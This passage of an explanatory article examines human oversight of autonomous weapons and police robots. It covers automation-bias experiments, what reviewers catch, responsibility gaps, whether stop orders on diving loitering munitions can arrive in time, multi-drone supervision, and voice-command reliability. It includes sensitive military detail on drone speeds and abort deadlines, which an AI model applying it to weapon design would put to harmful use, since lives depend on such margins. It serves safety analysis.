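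Beforehand, the researchers showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and the robot told them it could make mistakes. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with the student half the time. The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 people.

| | Students in the laboratory | People online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
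| Reversed the decision about the missile when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done much better by ignoring the robot. But they didn't know that its advice was random, and changing one's answer can be sensible. If a person is right with probability $p$ and the robot with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the robot is right when the two disagree is

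$$\frac{r(1-p)}{r(1-p)+p(1-r)}$$

If someone who is right 65% of the time disagrees with a robot she believes is right 80% of the time, she should put the chance that the robot is right at about 68%, so she should usually give way. The online participants did rate the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9, but they were wrong to believe this without evidence.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. This would have been hard in only 12 missions. A student who was right 72% of the time would expect a robot that was right 90% of the time to disagree with her about four times. The actual robot disagreed six times, a difference she could easily attribute to chance. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, either. Reviewers of real threat alerts may be in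 the same position if nobody tells them afterwards who was harmless.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students were about as likely to follow a life-size robot in the room as the same robot on a screen. Online, people changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 68 to 69% with machines that talked to them about their choices. So police software could have this effect without a friendly voice. But people were less likely to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilian.

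The participants were not trained operators, and nobody could be hurt. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and that it wasn't particularly stressful. Real stakes could make people check more carefully, but stress could make them rely on the machine more, so the experiments could overstate or understate the problem.

### Soldiers, judges and fingerprint examiners

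Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to say ten times whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each answer. Usually an AI or a human analyst then made a suggestion, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could change their answer. People did so in 23% of cases.

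That figure combines switches to right and wrong answers, so it measures how much the advice influenced people, not how often it led them into error. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people were right only 53% of the time on a question with two possible answers. They could hardly do the task, so they had little to lose by taking advice. They switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that difficulty increases reliance, but only modestly in this task.

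People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to follow the AI's suggestion to switch. Their estimated chance of doing so was 29%, compared with 19% for people with the least familiarity and 22% for those with the most. If the same holds for operators, a short introduction to a machine could leave them more reliant on it than no introduction would.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They estimate from their model that when the machine's advice was wrong and the aircraft's features were clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser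 had been extensively tested, while this information made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

Both percentages probably understate how often people give way to a machine that contradicts them. The number of rounds in the analysis matches the total number of easy rounds with machine advice, including those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to switch. The same problem undermines the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions to reach 45% of all rounds. The count of rejections seems to include everyone who had already given the right answer.

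The gap between cadets and the public is probably real, though. Cadets were better at recognising the aircraft in practice (77% against 52%), so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to make this error. The experiment can't show whether their training explains the gap, because they also knew more about AI, had volunteered, and took the test three years later than the public. Cadets are also students, so the experiment didn't test people who do the job.

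A longer study suggests that some of this influence has little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot changed their choice, as did 48% of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. There was no right answer, so these changes aren't automation bias, but they show that three months of working together didn't make the cadets hard to sway.

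Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the list of possible matches from a fingerprint database before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

Judges, however, overrule machines quite often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time, and others that found frequent overrides. The review also suggests that racial bias may explain some overrides, so frequent overruling isn't proof of good supervision. Judges also usually have a case file and more than ten seconds to decide. There seem to be no published experiments in which police officers receive wrong machine advice about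 a threat.

### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a machine scans 1,000 people and wrongly flags 20 as dangerous. If reviewers reject 30% of the wrong flags, 14 harmless people are still at risk of force, compared with 4 if reviewers reject 80%.

A reviewer could reach 80% by rejecting most of what she sees, so we also need to count the correct flags she rejects. Suppose the machine has correctly flagged another 40 people as dangerous. All these figures are invented.

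| Reviewer | Harmless people still flagged (of 20) | Dangerous people wrongly cleared (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects 30% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones | 14 | 2 |
| Rejects 80% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones | 4 | 4 |
| Rejects 80% of all flags at random | 4 | 32 |

The last two reviewers protect harmless people equally well, but the last one contributes no judgement. She spares 10 more harmless people than the reviewer in the second row, but also clears 30 more dangerous ones. That is an improvement only if using force on a harmless person is more than three times as bad as clearing a dangerous one. It may well be for police who have surrounded a warehouse, because wrongly rejecting a flag would mainly delay them. But a crew that wrongly rejects a flag on a real incoming missile could be killed.

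Reviewers who look only at flags will not find a dangerous person the machine missed. Catching errors of omission requires someone to check a sample of the people it did not flag.

To know which row its reviewers belong in, an organisation has to find out afterwards who was really dangerous. Police can usually do this by searching and questioning people, but armies often can't. If officials assume that the people they killed were fighters unless someone proves otherwise, the records are biased, as Holbrook and colleagues warn, and a reviewer who approved everything would look excellent.

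### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to show the reviewer the image behind the alert, which she needs in order to catch a mistake, but this isn't enough. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time. Both faces stayed on the screen until the person answered, yet wrong advice still made people do worse. Adding a score for how similar the faces are doesn't seem to help either. Kokje and colleagues cite three earlier studies of such scores, and none found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice.

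A reviewer could instead make her own judgement before the advice appears. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* also found a steep fall in performance when face-matching software was wrong, and it cites preliminary evidence that judging first reduces overreliance. Holbrook and colleagues point to a study in which similar measures worked for planning healthy meals. But in their own experiments everyone answered before hearing the robot, and most still gave way when it disagreed. They might have given way more often if the robot had spoken first, which neither experiment tested. Judging first is therefore worth trying, but it can't be a complete solution when the reviewer is unsure of herself. A record of first and final answers would also show how often the machine changed people's minds and whether it changed them for the better.

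Kokje and colleagues tried a milder version, in which people saw the software's advice only if they asked for it. People asked in about 27% of cases, and overall they did no better or worse than when the advice was always shown. Each person saw only about 12 wrong predictions, six under each arrangement, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

There is better evidence for warnings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked volunteers to diagnose an imaginary disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture, with help from a biased machine. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the machine was wrong 20% of the time made them follow its mistakes less than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same. Warnings also reduced people's tendency to keep repeating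 the machine's bias after they stopped getting its help. A guard who has worked for months with software that flags the wrong people might likewise keep suspecting the same people after the software is gone.

But in the third experiment, although the warning helped somewhat, people whom the machine helped still made more errors than people who worked alone. This machine was biased by design, so the result doesn't mean that machine help is usually harmful, only that a warning can't make a bad machine safe. Holbrook's robot also said that it was fallible, with little apparent effect, and people can easily forget such a general statement by the time a particular alert arrives.

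Training on the machine's actual failures might work better, because it shows people what a mistake looks like. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw a machine fail early followed it less, although some people then become too reluctant to use it. An organisation could also add known mistakes to the daily alerts and record how many its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If an alert could lead to force, the system would have to reveal the test before anyone acted on it.

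The case for a second reviewer rests mostly on arithmetic, since there seems to be little direct evidence for decisions about force. One reviewer who rejects 30% of 20 wrong flags lets 14 through. If a second reviewer independently rejects the same share, and either can block a flag, about 10 get through ($20 \times 0.7^2 = 9.8$). Two reviewers would also clear nearly twice as many dangerous people as one. But two people who see the same picture and the same advice are likely to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 14 wrong flags still get through. A second reviewer who knows that the first approved the flag has one more reason to agree, so it would probably be better to show her the picture without the machine's verdict or her colleague's.

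### Who answers for the mistake?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". It is unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control, and the makers and users of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considered who could be responsible if such a weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier. The programmers could not foresee the particular attack, the commander didn't choose it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and so concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

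Having a person approve a machine's decision may not close the gap in responsibility, because that person can be blamed without having much real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the machine and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The US Navy's decision to blame the crew of the USS John S. McCain, whose steering system investigators later criticised, fits this description fairly well, as does the Army board's proposal to reprimand the Patriot director.

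Organisations also have a motive for creating such a role. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about military uses of AI. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Adding a human reviewer could therefore make a weapon more acceptable to the public even if she caught hardly any of its mistakes.

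The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders and designers remain answerable because they chose to use or supply a machine they knew would make mistakes. After proper testing, the owners of the machine in the example would know that it wrongly flags about 20 people in every 1,000 and that their reviewers approve 14 of those flags, even though nobody can predict which harmless people it will flag. A commander who uses it anyway has accepted that risk on behalf of those people, much as one who orders shelling accepts that some shells will miss.

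This is a good reply for errors that testing can reveal, but it is weaker when a machine fails in conditions that nobody had reason to test. It also establishes moral responsibility more easily than criminal guilt. If the owners didn't test the machine, their ignorance is a poor excuse, because not testing it was also their choice.

Designers and commanders also decide how much a reviewer can do. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures tell people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers behind those procedures, not with the operator's bias. A commander who allowed 20 seconds for each name, as Israeli officers alleged happened with Lavender, would also be at fault. It is fair to blame a reviewer for approving a wrong flag if she had the picture, enough time to study it and real freedom to reject the flag. An inquiry could test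 that freedom by checking how often reviewers in her unit had rejected flags and what happened to them when they did.

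## Can a stop order arrive in time?

A guard may notice that a robot has picked the wrong person and still be too slow to stop it. The time she has runs from the first visible sign of the error to the moment when the harm becomes irreversible. It must be longer than all the delays on the way to a stop:

$$T_{\text{available}} > t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{recognition}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{transmission}} + t_{\text{response}}$$

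Suppose a drone dives at 50 metres per second from a height of 150 metres, and a child walks up to the target just as the dive begins. The drone will hit in 3.0 seconds. The operator takes 2.0 seconds to recognise the child and decide to stop, the link delays the video and the command by a total of 0.3 seconds, and the drone takes 0.5 seconds to respond. The stop therefore takes effect after 2.8 seconds, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the drone is 10 metres away. If a satellite link adds one more second, the order takes effect 0.8 seconds too late, even if the operator reacts just as quickly.

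The self-targeting robot in the warehouse is much easier to stop if it has to reach the cleaner to hurt him, for example because it carries a stun gun that works on contact. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it takes 10 seconds to cover 14 metres.

| Case | Time available | Time needed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving drone | 3.0 s | 2.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Diving drone, one more second of delay | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | −0.8 s |
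| Walking robot | 10.0 s | 2.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Walking robot, one more second of delay | 10.0 s | 3.8 s | 6.2 s |

A slow robot with a gun doesn't have this advantage. A bullet crosses 14 metres in well under a tenth of a second, so a stop order has to arrive before the robot fires, however slowly it walks. A police dog is more like the drone, since at 10 metres per second it takes 3 seconds to cover 30 metres.

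### How long people and links take

The assumed 2.0 seconds for recognition and decision apply to someone who is already watching the right screen. People who only monitor a machine can lose track of the situation and then need time to catch up. Boulanin and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as one of many accidents that followed a sudden handover from autopilot to pilot. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, the commander in charge of the missiles asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

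Much of the research on taking back control from a machine comes from driving, and its results don't transfer easily to weapons. In a typical driving study, the car sounds an alarm and the driver takes the wheel. A drone that has picked the wrong target raises no alarm, because its software hasn't detected a mistake. The operator has to spot the error unprompted on a small, slightly delayed picture, so she could easily need more time than the driver did.

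*FleetScape* (2026), which tests a display for supervising fleets of inspection drones, allows a pilot 5 seconds to understand a problem such as lost GPS before about 33 seconds of manual flying. The 5 seconds are a planning figure, not a measured reaction time. But if an operator who is looking elsewhere needs close to that long, the 3-second dive will be over before she understands what she is seeing.

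Physics sets a minimum for the link. A radio signal covers 10 kilometres in about 33 microseconds, so on a short direct link nearly all the delay comes from the equipment that compresses, sends and displays the video. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres up. The video has to go up to it and down again, and so does the command, which takes

$$\frac{4 \times 35{,}800\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} \approx 0.48\ \text{s}$$

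at the speed of light. Half a second is already more than the diving drone's margin, before any equipment adds its own delay. Satellites in low orbit are so much closer that the distance hardly matters.

Fifty metres per second is fast for a small attack drone in level flight, though a dive can add speed. An older datasheet for the American Switchblade, hosted by Electronics Datasheets, gives 55 to 85 knots, or about 28 to 44 metres per second. Its maker, AeroVironment (2017), gives its usual height as below 500 feet, about 150 metres. A straight drop from 150 metres would take 3.4 to 5.3 seconds at those speeds. The Институte for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* gives the Lancet-3's advertised maximum speed as 80 to 110 km/h. Janes' *WB Group unveils Warmate TL variant* reports that the Polish Warmate TL flies at about 500 metres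 with a top speed of 120 km/h, so a straight drop at that speed would take 15 seconds.

The operator has the full fifteen seconds to send a stop order only if the error is visible from the start. From 500 metres up, a child may be a few pixels. If the operator can't recognise her until the drone is 100 metres away, the extra height gives no more time to stop it.

### When is it too late to call off an attack?

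The Switchblade, the Lancet and the Warmate are loitering munitions, which are drones with built-in warheads that can circle over an area before diving into a target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 such weapons and found that makers or analysts credit most of them with an abort function, often called a "wave-off". The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) notes that ordinary rockets and mortars have no such function. The US Army required a wave-off for its small loitering munition. The US Air Force had earlier dropped LOCAAS, a more autonomous loitering munition, because it judged the lack of human oversight too risky.

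An abort function is only useful if the operator knows her deadline, and makers are vague about it.

| Weapon | Latest moment to abort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | "At any time" | Maker's release |
| Mini Harpy | "Up to the last moment" | Maker's statement |
| Hero-120 | "Shortly before impact" | Reference website |
| Harop | None given | Maker's brochure |
| Switchblade | Two seconds before impact | Indian exam-preparation site |

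The Switchblade 600 claim comes from ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), and the Mini Harpy claim comes from its maker, IAI, as quoted by Janes. *UVision Hero-120* adds that an aborted Hero-120 goes back to circling and can land by parachute. UVision's *HERO 120 brochure* (2025) and IAI's *HAROP* (2025) mention aborting but give no deadline. The only figure for a deadline is on Drishti IAS, a website for people preparing for Indian civil service exams, which doesn't make the figure's origin clear. It's a weak source, but the figure is more believable than "at any time", which can't be literally true because an order that arrives a tenth of a second before the explosion would be too late.

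If two seconds is right, an operator who needs a further 2.0 seconds to recognise an error and decide would have to see it at least 4 seconds before impact, even on a link with no delay. At 44 metres per second, the drone is then about 175 metres from the target. That is more than its usual height above the ground, so in a steep dive the operator would need to have seen the problem before the dive began.

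The deadline also depends on what the drone does when it receives the order. If it has to pull up from a vertical dive, it loses height equal to the radius of its turn. At 50 metres per second and a sharp turn of 5 g (an assumed figure), that is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{50^2}{49} \approx 51\ \text{m}$$

so it must start turning about 1.0 second before impact. With 1.0 second for the response instead of 0.5, the stop in the original example fails by 0.3 seconds. Swerving to one side or disarming the warhead could be quicker, but a swerving drone may hit someone else, and a disarmed one still hits the child at 50 metres per second.

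Some demonstrations show that a weapon can break off an attack when ordered to. The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone From the Back of a Marine Corps UH-1* describes a test in which a Hero 400EC drone, controlled from a helicopter, locked onto floating hulks and metal containers, began its attacks and broke them off before impact. But the testers had planned the aborts, so nobody had to notice a mistake, which is the slowest part of stopping an attack.

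It isn't clear that every advertised abort works during the dive. Axios' *The "kamikaze" drones the U.S. is giving to Ukraine* (2022) reports that a Switchblade operator can call off a strike if civilians are in the area. Bode and Watts say the usual abort function lets operators call off a strike if conditions change between detecting a target and authorising the strike. Taken literally, this means only that an operator can decline to authorise the strike, which she could do without an abort button. A buyer who cares about civilians should ask how late an abort order still works at each speed and dive angle, and ask for the test results.

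Software can abort an attack much faster than a person can, but only if it detects the reason to abort. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, automatically breaks off and resumes circling if the radar signal disappears. This protects a radar crew who switch off their set, but not a passer-by standing next to a radar that is still on.

### One person, several machines

Armies and companies want one operator to supervise several machines, and engineers estimate how many with a measure called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator spends on it each time:

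$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can attend to four robots. While one robot works alone for 60 seconds, she can give the other three 20 seconds each.

The number of robots one person can control varies widely with the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 8. *FleetScape* estimates that each drone needs attention about every 263 seconds. If every interaction took 38 seconds, as manual flying did, one operator could handle about seven drones by its formula, which leaves out the "plus one".

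None of these numbers is a safe limit for machines that use force, because fan-out is the number of machines at which the operator has no time left. With four robots in the example, she spends 20 seconds out of every 80 on each, so an alert that comes early has to wait. If all four need her at once, the last one waits a minute.

An operator who supervises fewer robots is less likely to be busy when one of them needs her, but it can still happen. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots practising laboratory tasks would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. At the upper end, each robot needs help about 3% of the time. If the robots run into trouble independently, the chance that at least one of the other nine already needs her when an alert arrives is about 25%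 ($1 - 0.969^9$), even though she is free more than two-thirds of the time.

*Reverse to Advance* suggests pausing the robot that is waiting. This works well for a robot arm and probably for the robot in the warehouse, but a drone in a dive can't pause. Alerts about force are also unlikely to be independent. If four drones carry the same software and a school bus drives into view, all four may mistake it for the same military vehicle within a second. In the 3.0-second dive, the link and the response take 0.8 seconds, which leaves the operator 2.2 seconds, enough to check only one drone, so the other three hit the bus.

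The Warmate's maker, WB Group, claims that one operator can effectively control up to ten in a coordinated attack, according to Bode and Watts. Suppose that all ten are Warmate TLs and start their 15-second descents together. With the same 0.8 seconds for link and response, an operator who spent 2 seconds on each target could check seven, if she checked none of them twice. WB Group's claim may be accurate for sending ten drones to their targets, but in this example one operator could not judge all ten targets in time.

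A single order that stops every machine solves part of the problem, because an operator can give it to ten drones as quickly as to one. But it would stop the correct attacks along with the wrong one, so she might hesitate to use it.

More staff would also help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people are needed to run a team of unmanned vehicles safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a camera or a weapon), and one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people, whereas the fan-out example gives them a single operator. Staffing at Murphy and Burke's level would remove most of the labour savings that make armies want these machines, but of the two methods, only theirs is designed for safety.

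### What silence means

If the operator doesn't respond in time, the outcome depends on the machine's default. If she has a veto, the machine uses force unless she objects. If it needs her authorisation, it does nothing until she agrees. Suppose the machine proposes 100 wrong targets and 100 right ones, and she decides in time on 60 of each, with 90% of her decisions correct in both groups (invented figures). With a veto, the machine would use force against 46 wrong targets and 94 right ones. If it needed her authorisation, it would use force against 6 wrong targets and 54 right ones.

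| Rule | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 46 | 94 |
| Required authorisation | 6 | 54 |

The two rules differ by 40 in each column, and those are the cases she didn't reach. If she always decided in time, and the rule didn't affect her judgement, the results would be identical. So the choice of rule matters most when time is short, and it should depend on whether a missed target or a wrong one does more harm. There is a reasonable case for a veto in missile defence, because forty missed ballistic missiles could kill a great many people. When a robot misses a suspect in a surrounded building, the police mostly just wait longer, so it is hard to see why a police robot should ever treat silence as permission.

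The same rule determines what drones do while they wait for a busy operator. If she has only a veto, three of the four drones that misidentified the bus will attack it before she gets to them, whereas if they need her authorisation, they will keep circling.

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a pilot had something close to a veto over an armed drone. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes how the drone ranked several objects on a snowy range, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The pilot had a continuous link to the drone but never used it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports about 200 seconds of reconnaissance in a mission that took under 320 seconds, so the pilot probably had time to object. The drone worked without the pilot, but it attacked the kind of vehicle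 its operators had set it to attack, so the test doesn't show whether the pilot would have caught a mistake.

Whether a veto is enough is also an ethical question, which Boulanin and colleagues leave open. Someone who doesn't veto an attack may have decided that it was right or may have been looking at another screen, and the machine attacks in both cases. If the attack requires authorisation, someone must at least act to approve it, and can be asked afterwards why they did.

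Authorisation has its own time limit, though. Roff and Moyes say that a person must start the use of force while the information behind the decision is still relevant. An approval based on an empty street becomes less reliable with every second the drone takes to get there. A single approval can also cover too many strikes. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes software from a company called Swarmer that lets an operator order strikes on targets marked in a video. The software then determines when each bomber acts, and the bombers keep attacking until they register the target as destroyed. If someone walks out with his hands up after the first bomb, only an abort can prevent further strikes.

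So a weapon that needs authorisation still needs a stop order in case something changes afterwards. One way to combine the two is to make the operator hold down a button throughout the drone's approach. If she lets go, even because she has fainted or looked away, the drone breaks off the attack. She still has to recognise an error in time, and an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link.

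### Designs that gain time

Slowing the approach is the simplest change. At 25 metres per second instead of 50, the dive takes 6.0 seconds and the spare time rises from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds. But defenders get twice as long to shoot the drone down, and a lorry moving at 15 metres per second travels 90 metres during the dive instead of 45. IAI built the Mini Harpy for targets that appear for only a few seconds at a time, and a slower drone would miss many of them.

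Pausing before using force can give the operator more time to order a stop. The Switchblade 600 can circle a target several times to confirm it before attacking, according to ASDNews. Battery life limits how long smaller weapons can wait. The older Switchblade stays up for 10 minutes, so a one-minute pause uses a tenth of its flight time. In the warehouse, a robot could stop several metres from the person it has found and wait until the operator has looked at him. The delay would do police very little harm if the man is unarmed. If he is the robber, it gives him an easy shot at the robot, but that is much less serious than tasering the cleaner.

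The operator can also make late surprises less likely by attacking only when the ground around the target is empty. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in the 3.0-second dive, so if nobody is within 15 metres of the blast area when the dive starts, nobody running at that speed can reach it before impact. For a car at 15 metres per second, the distance is 45 metres. This precaution doesn't depend on a working abort button. It would rule out most targets in a city, which is a serious military disadvantage, but cities are also where a stop order is most likely to be too late. Keeping the whole search area small also helps, because fewer targets are likely to need a decision at once.

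A shortage of time, like jamming, justifies letting a drone finish an approved attack but not letting it choose the target. An analyst quoted by UNN says that AI comes into play when an operator can't respond within fractions of a second. But people control much of the timing, because they decide how fast the drone flies and how close it gets before it selects a target.

Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which automatically shoot at anti-tank rockets in the last moments of flight, when the crew has no time to veto each shot. Boulanin and colleagues note that the operator can switch the system off when the surroundings make it dangerous to use. If soldiers are walking beside the vehicle, the crew has to decide before anyone fires a rocket whether to switch the system off, which would leave the vehicle less protected until the soldiers have moved away.

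## What happens when a voice or radio command fails?

Suppose a guard in the warehouse sees the self-targeting robot turn towards the cleaner and shouts "Stop!" The robot's microphone has to pick up the shout, and its software has to turn the sound into words and match the words to a command. If several robots are working there, the software also has to work out which one the guard means. It may also check whether he is entitled to give orders. It can cut power to the weapon only after these steps, and then report that it has done so. An operator at a console doesn't need speech recognition, but her order has to cross a radio link, which walls can weaken and an enemy can jam.

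### From a shout to a command

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for giving spoken orders to a group of drones. One program transcribes the speech. From the transcript, a small language model outputs an action, the drone or team it applies to, any details such as a location, and a confidence score. The system rejects actions that the drone can't perform at that moment. The operator has to repeat the order if the confidence score is low, or confirm it if the score is middling.

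The researchers tested the speech recognition on synthetic voices with 11 accents, in quiet and with background noise. They also tried rules that correct likely transcription errors, such as "drone too" for "drone two".

| Conditions | Right action | Right drone or team | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no correction | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
| Quiet, with correction | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
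| Noise, no correction | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Noise, with correction | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

These figures may understate what such a system can do, because the researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of about 15% of orders and some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand. But the figures may also overstate it, because none of the synthetic voices sounded out of breath or afraid.

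The software was worst at identifying the right drone, but a stop order can avoid that step by halting every robot in the building. The software then has to get only the action right, which it did 84.6% of the time in noise instead of 62.9%. Halting them all also interrupts the robots that are doing what they should.

Ambiguous words are another problem. In this system, "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone land or fly back, while "suspend" makes it hover. When someone says "halt" or "stop what you are doing", the language model may pick the wrong one. On an armed drone, this wouldn't matter much if every such command made the weapon safe before the software decided where the drone should go.

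Ameri and colleagues require confirmation for critical commands such as "abort", however high the confidence score. They do so because they wanted the system never to carry out a critical command that nobody had given, but by their measure the rate of such failures was still 15% in noise and 7% in quiet, even with correction. An inspection drone could hurt people if it mistook "report" for "abort" and landed on a road.

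For a stop order on a weapon, though, requiring confirmation seems a mistake, because the operator has to get two messages through instead of one. If each has an 84.6% chance of getting through and the two are independent, both succeed only about 72% of the time. Once a drone is diving, there is also no time for the second message. It makes more sense to require confirmation for orders to start using force and to carry out stop orders immediately.

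A machine can also recognise an order correctly and still not act on it. It may be waiting for a confirmation that the operator doesn't know she has to give, or its motor controller may have frozen. She therefore learns more from a reply that the weapon has no power than from one that says "stop received". The reply about power should come from a sensor on the weapon's circuit, not from the program that recognised the order.

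### Noise, accents and other people's voices

Speech recognition is harder when the microphone is on the drone. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, study voice commands for drones that prune pine trees, whose operators' hands are occupied. Recognising speech on the ground would mean sending every "stop" by radio, so they put the software on the drone, where the rotors are 20 to 60 decibels louder than a person speaking a few metres away. The software has to distinguish between ten short commands, other words, and the absence of speech. They tested it on recorded words mixed with noise from a drone that was not in the training data.

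| Rotor noise compared with speech | Trained in quiet | Trained with another drone's noise | Best version in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Equally powerful | 61.2% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| 10 times as powerful | 23.3% | 69.9% | 76.9% |
| 32 times as powerful | 15.8% | 42.8% | 59.1% |

A buyer who tests this software in an office could see 98% accuracy and learn almost nothing about how it will work in flight. Even the second row is optimistic, because in the real recordings that Lin and colleagues drew on, human sounds reaching microphones on drones were always weaker than the rotor noise, by 2.5 to 57 decibels.

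Some versions that adapt to the rotor noise also did 9 to 16 percentage points worse just after the throttle changed, because they need about two seconds to adjust. This matters little for pruning, but a drone that speeds up to attack changes its rotor noise at about the moment when someone would shout at it to stop.

The software also reacted to sounds that weren't commands. With only rotor noise, the better versions produced about one false command an hour. When a loudspeaker played speech near the drone, every version produced more than 100 an hour. The researchers roughly halved that number by adding other words and noises to the training. The recorded speech contained some of the command words, so the software recognized some of these words correctly, but they came from the wrong speaker. At a police standoff, where several officers may be shouting at a suspect and at each other, the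 robot could pick up a "Go!" or "Back!" that was meant for someone else.

Lin and colleagues suggest a wake word, a name the operator has to say before each command. This would help with "go", but a frightened bystander who shouted only "Stop!" would be unable to stop the machine. Exempting "stop" from the wake word would cause some needless stops, but these matter little in the warehouse.

Speech recognition accuracy also varies with accent and language. Ameri and colleagues' system was initially less accurate with Indian and South African accents than with American and Canadian ones, and their corrections helped most with the accents it had handled worst. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Through Domain-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), before any correction, added noise reduced accuracy from 75% to 59% for English drone commands but only from 97% to 96% for Spanish ones. Accuracy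 in one language therefore doesn't reliably predict accuracy in another.

Results are much better at close range. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports a pilot laboratory test in which software got about 7% of characters wrong when one person spoke from a metre away, even with loud background noise from loudspeakers. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a robot in noise like that of a busy restaurant recognised "stop robot" ten times out of ten, but "open tool" only seven. As with the dogs' release tests, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

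None of these experiments included gunfire or a speaker in real danger. *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that ordinary speech recognition gets much worse once the noise is louder than the speech. It describes sensors worn on the skin that still pick up a signal at 125 decibels, where ordinary microphones fail. That doesn't show that the sensors can be used to recognise words at that level, and a handgun shot is even louder. They might let a soldier or police officer give orders through steady noise, but they wouldn't help the cleaner, who isn't wearing one.

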